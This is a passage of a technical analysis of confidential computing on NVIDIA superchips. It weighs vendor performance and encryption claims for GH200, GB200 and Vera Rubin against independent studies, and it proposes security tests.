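NVIDIA's undated product page *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the performance of confidential computing as "up to 98%" of an unprotected system's. This is a best case. The page doesn't name the GPU, model or test, and it notes that results depend on the workload and configuration. Both this page and Aubrey promise near-native performance for Vera Rubin but give no measurement.

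The 98% figure would be a poor guide to superchips even if it came with more detail. Staging slows transfers between CPU and GPU, so a model that fits in GPU memory should lose little speed. A program that constantly reads weights or KV caches from CPU memory depends far more on the link. On Vera Rubin, such a program would avoid staging, but every cache line would pass through link encryption and possibly a permission lookup. A useful test would compare GPU reads of a Realm's memory with the same reads in ordinary mode, using sequential reads and reads scattered across hundreds of gigabytes. The scattered reads would show whether the host can keep enough of its permission table in its caches.

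The same product page advertises confidential computing with "no code changes", but further down it limits this claim to "many supported workloads". The release notes support the narrower claim. They list dozens of CUDA functions that do not work in confidential mode, including several that give the GPU direct access to CPU memory.

### A link that is hard to tap

NVLink-C2C, the link between CPU and GPU in GH200, never leaves the module, so it can reasonably be argued that it does not need encryption. An attacker can insert an interposer between a PCIe card and its slot, but NVLink-C2C has no such connector. To record everything sent in one direction, an attacker would have to tap all 90 data signals inside a finished module and store 450 GB per second. Tapping only a few signals might reveal something, but would still risk destroying the module.

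Arm accepts this reasoning and requires encryption only for links someone could physically reach. NVIDIA seems to apply a similar rule to GPU memory. Its 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, but not for Hopper or the B200, whose memory is inside the package.

The argument applies only to attackers who tap or alter the link from outside. Compromised GPU firmware runs at one end of the link, so neither a short link nor an encrypted one hinders it.

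Vera Rubin also weakens the argument, because in servers with two Vera processors, NVLink-C2C connects the processors to each other and may be easier to reach than a link between chips on one module. GamesBeat describes the encryption of NVLink-C2C partly as a way to extend confidential computing across several CPUs.

Physical attackers can also target the memory instead of the link. Grace and Vera use LPDDR memory, which manufacturers conventionally solder to the board or the processor's package. Vera's comes in removable modules so that technicians can replace a faulty one, but this also lets an attacker insert an interposer between a module and the board. Battering RAM used an interposer to restore old encrypted data on other processors, and a separate key for each virtual machine does not by itself stop this. The CPU also has to detect that the data is out of date, and NVIDIA's description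 of Vera does not mention such a check. An interposer would have to keep up with 9,600 million transfers per second on each signal, which could be a serious obstacle.

### What independent researchers have tested

Outside researchers have measured how superchips share memory far more thoroughly than how they protect it. The table sets the main claims against the superchip studies by Fusco, Schieffer, Graddon, Nazaraliyev and their colleagues:

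| Claim | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU programs can use ordinary CPU memory directly | GH200 and GB200 | Confirmed |
| NVLink-C2C carries 450 GB/s in each direction | GH200 | GPU reads reach about 419 GB/s |
| MIG keeps tenants apart | GH200 | Partly contradicted: a spy can identify other tenants' programs, but did not read their data |
| The CPU rejects physical addresses that the GPU never obtained | Not tested in these studies | Unknown |
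| Realms can safely share private memory with a coherent GPU | Not tested in these studies | NVIDIA's announcement for Vera Rubin |
| NVLink-C2C encryption stops an interposer | Not tested in these studies | NVIDIA's announcement for Vera Rubin |
| Attestation covers the whole rack | Not tested in these studies | NVIDIA's announcement for Vera Rubin |
| Confidential mode runs at near-native speed on a superchip | Not tested in these studies | NVIDIA's announcement for Vera Rubin |

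The gaps in the last four rows are expected, since these studies used GH200 or GB200 and NVIDIA presents the features as new in Vera Rubin. The gap in the fourth row is more significant, because researchers have had GH200 for years, but all four groups ran ordinary GPU programs, which supply only virtual addresses.

Vera Rubin would make some security tests easier. A researcher who controls the hypervisor could try to read a Realm's memory from the CPU, or move one of its pages to another Realm and check whether the GPU can still reach it. The researcher could also load outdated GPU firmware and see whether attestation reports it. None of these tests requires breaking into the GPU. The CPU's address check is harder to test, because a correctly behaving GPU never sends a request that the CPU should refuse. NVIDIA could test it by sending forged requests from a modified GPU, and publish the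 method and results.
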